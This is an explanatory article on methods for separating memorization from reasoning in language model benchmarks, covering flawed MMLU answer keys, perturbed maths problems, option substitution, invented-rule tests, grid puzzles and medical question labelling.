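Examiners can also leave out the options and have a second model compare the tested model's own answer with the correct one. Chandak and colleagues tested this on the hardest MATH problems, where a computer program can reliably check such answers. The second model had only 1.7 billion parameters, but agreement between its grades and the program's was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For grades from a multiple-choice version of the same problems, agreement was only 0.26, mostly because the tested model chose the right option for problems it could not solve without seeing the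 options.

### Wrong answer keys

A model that reasons correctly still loses marks if the answer key is wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, two correct options or missing information. One formal logic question has two formulas as options that differ only by an unnecessary pair of brackets, but only one is marked correct.

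Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. In about a third of them, the answer key was wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each scored 60% in virology overall but 91% on the questions without errors.

This may explain why virology scores improved so little with model size in the Gopher results. Global facts, the other recall-heavy subject with a small gain, has errors in more than 10% of its questions, and some of the sources that the experts consulted for it contradicted each other.

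Errors in an answer key normally lower the score of a model that answers correctly, but a model that has memorized the key can get credit for matching its wrong answers. In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others, which Gema and colleagues consider possible evidence of memorization. The evidence is weak, however, because some of the faulty questions are badly worded but have a correct answer in the key.

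### Changing the numbers or adding a detail

If a model has learned a method, it should be able to apply it to other numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which a computer can change the names and numbers without changing the method. In another version, the researchers added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. A problem about counting apples might mention that five of them are smaller than the rest. The added clause lowered accuracy by as much as 65%.

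If a model's score drops when the numbers in a question are changed, the model may have remembered the original answer, or the new arithmetic may be harder. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates logical errors from calculation errors, which become more common as the numbers grow. After the mildest change of numbers, the rate of logical errors rose by about 6 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by about 1 point for GPT-4o. It fell by 2 points for two other small models.

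Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem tests whether a model can decide which information matters. This is part of reasoning, so a large drop in score shows a real weakness. But a model can fail in this way and still carry out every calculation correctly, and school problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers.

Newer models handle these changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o mini, an older small model, collapsed when given distracting text, and the stronger models handled most changes of wording and format.

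Models still lose accuracy on harder problems with more drastic changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrites AIME competition problems in 13 ways, including one that arranges the text vertically in a winding path. On average, accuracy fell by 53% for a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model and by 47% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion. Most of the leading closed models lost little accuracy, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. A model has to decipher the scrambled text before it can start on the mathematics, so a large drop may show only that it could not read the problem.

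Programming tests give similar results for models from late 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the modified tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models still completed most of the modified tasks, so familiarity with the originals can explain only part of their success.

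### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Questions outside mathematics are harder to alter without changing their difficulty. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, found a method that works in any subject. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the correct option. A model can no longer succeed by recognizing the right answer and has to reject the other three options.

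On 13,346 MMLU questions, the models lost an average of 57% of their correct answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, GPT-4o from 84% to 58%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, started lower, at 72%, but fell only to 60%, ending above both GPT-4o and Claude.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on memorization instead of reasoning. There are at least two other explanations:

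- **The new question requires more knowledge.** A candidate may know the right answer without being able to rule out every wrong one. If the chance of correctly rejecting each wrong option is 90%, the chance of rejecting all three is 0.9³, or 73%.
- **Models may avoid this option.** GPT-3.5 scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. "None of the others" is usually wrong in real exams, so a model may have learned not to choose it.

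Contamination is not the main cause, because the models also lost half of their correct answers on a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. The slightly greater loss on MMLU could come from contamination or from other differences between the exams.

The researchers did not test people on the altered questions or tell the models to write out their steps. Scores fell less for the two models trained to reason at length than for most others, and generally less for newer models than for older ones, whatever their size. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

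### Invented rules and logic puzzles

Another approach is to use questions that require almost no outside knowledge. *KOR-Bench* (2024) supplies invented rules that the model has to apply. For example, a rule might define a ⊕ b = 2a + b, and the model might have to compute 3 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 2). The inner operation gives 4, so the answer is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. A missing fact can't explain a wrong answer, although the model may have misread the rule or made a mistake in arithmetic. Unless the question has since leaked into its training text, a model that answers correctly has combined familiar skills in a new way.

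Traditional logic problems also require little knowledge, and models have improved at them quickly. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tracks leading models on one set of problems from December 2023 to June 2025. The earliest models usually wrote only "True" or "False" unless the researchers asked for more. Later models wrote out their reasoning unprompted, and by June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 solved nearly all the problems.

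Grid puzzles can be made harder just by enlarging the grid. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 kinds of puzzle at four difficulty levels.

| Model | Trivial | Easy for people | Normal for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

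The rules are the same at every level, so a missing fact cannot explain the fall in scores. The models may still have reasoned on the smaller puzzles, because even rare mistakes add up over a long solution. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete 82% of 20-step puzzles but only 5% of 300-step ones. The scores at the hardest level show that the models were not reliable enough for such long chains of inference.

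Each level had only five examples of each kind of puzzle, or 105 puzzles per level, so GPT-5's 5.7% means it solved six. Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, which may have mattered more on large grids, since even an ordinary Sudoku solution requires filling in 81 squares correctly. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Medical questions labelled as recall or reasoning

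Medical exams mix questions about single facts with long case descriptions. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, sorted the questions from 11 biomedical tests into these two types. They used a classifier based on PubMedBERT, a small language model for medical text, and trained it on a test whose questions experts had already labelled as knowledge or reasoning.

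On 100 unseen questions, the classifier agreed with the labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert did so 79% of the time. The classifier put only 32.8% of all the questions in the reasoning group. A much simpler classifier that used only the word count reached 72%, so the labels partly measure length. Automatic labels of this kind also contain errors. In *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions with a similar division, reviewers found that 8.4% of the labels they checked were clearly wrong.

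Every model Thapa and colleagues tested did worse on the reasoning questions. The researchers also repeated the test after starting each model's response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, to see whether the model could recover.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | All questions | All questions, after a wrong start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 71.7% | 68.0% |
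| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8 billion | 56.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| MedReason, 8 billion | 54.9% | 41.2% | 50.4% | 24.4% |

HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedReason, two medical models, scored similarly on the ordinary test. But after the wrong start, MedReason lost more than half of its correct answers, while HuatuoGPT-o1, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, lost about a seventh.

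The gap between the two types of question is harder to interpret because a case description usually requires knowledge as well as inference, and perhaps knowledge of rarer conditions. Suppose that each reasoning question requires one fact, that a model knows this fact as often as it answers knowledge questions correctly, and that it never guesses. Then o4-mini would get the remaining steps right 68.9/77.0 = 89% of the time, and GPT-4o 80% of the time. If the cases require more facts or rarer ones, these figures understate how well both models reason.

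The labels also mattered little for training. Thapa and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained on medical reasoning, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 7,627 difficult questions. When these were reasoning questions, its knowledge score rose by 3.1 points and its reasoning score by 1.9, and when they were knowledge questions, the scores rose by 2.2 and 1.6 points. The two types of question evidently draw on many of the same abilities.

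### When a wrong answer comes from a missing fact

A model may get a reasoning question wrong only because it lacks a fact, just as a doctor who reasons well may choose a dangerous treatment because they have never heard of a drug interaction. One way to test for this is to supply the missing facts, as in the earlier experiment with hints.

*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes another method. The researchers first asked each model about the individual facts behind a reasoning question and kept the question only if the model knew all of them. They then sorted the remaining mistakes into errors of knowledge and errors of logic.

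Some mistakes were still errors of knowledge. A model could state a fact correctly when asked directly, then get it wrong while reasoning. Such a model has stored the fact but does not retrieve it reliably, and more practice at logic might not help. The errors of logic are much better evidence of poor reasoning than the original score. However, the method gives each model a different set of questions, which makes the models' scores harder to compare.

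### People, remembered methods and new proofs

People also make mistakes on altered questions, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on pairs of everyday reasoning problems, some of which differed by a single word. Both were inconsistent, often on the same pairs, which suggests that people also rely on familiar patterns.

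But people do not fail in all the same ways as models. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) reports an experiment with problems about exponential growth. When the researchers changed the numbers, five language models became less accurate, while people's accuracy did not fall significantly. Of the people's errors, 82% were in calculation, but at least 95% of the models' errors on two sets of altered problems came from choosing the wrong steps. Those models are more than two years old, and newer ones might do as well as the people.

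Using a remembered method also doesn't rule out reasoning. A student who recognizes a quadratic equation and recalls the formula still has to identify a, b and c and carry out the steps. This counts as reasoning on the broad definition, though perhaps not on the stricter one used by Nwadike and colleagues. They recommend that researchers examine how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right.

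Berdoz and colleagues broke written solutions to the logic puzzles into separate claims and checked each one by computer. A Qwen3 model solved one puzzle correctly in both of two attempts, once directly and once after much wandering. Both attempts get the same score. Written steps are also imperfect evidence of reasoning, because a model's answer may not depend on everything it writes.

Recent computer-checked proofs of previously open problems are stronger evidence of inference than any exam score, because no answer key contained them. But a system that can prove a new theorem may still answer an exam question about number theory from memory.
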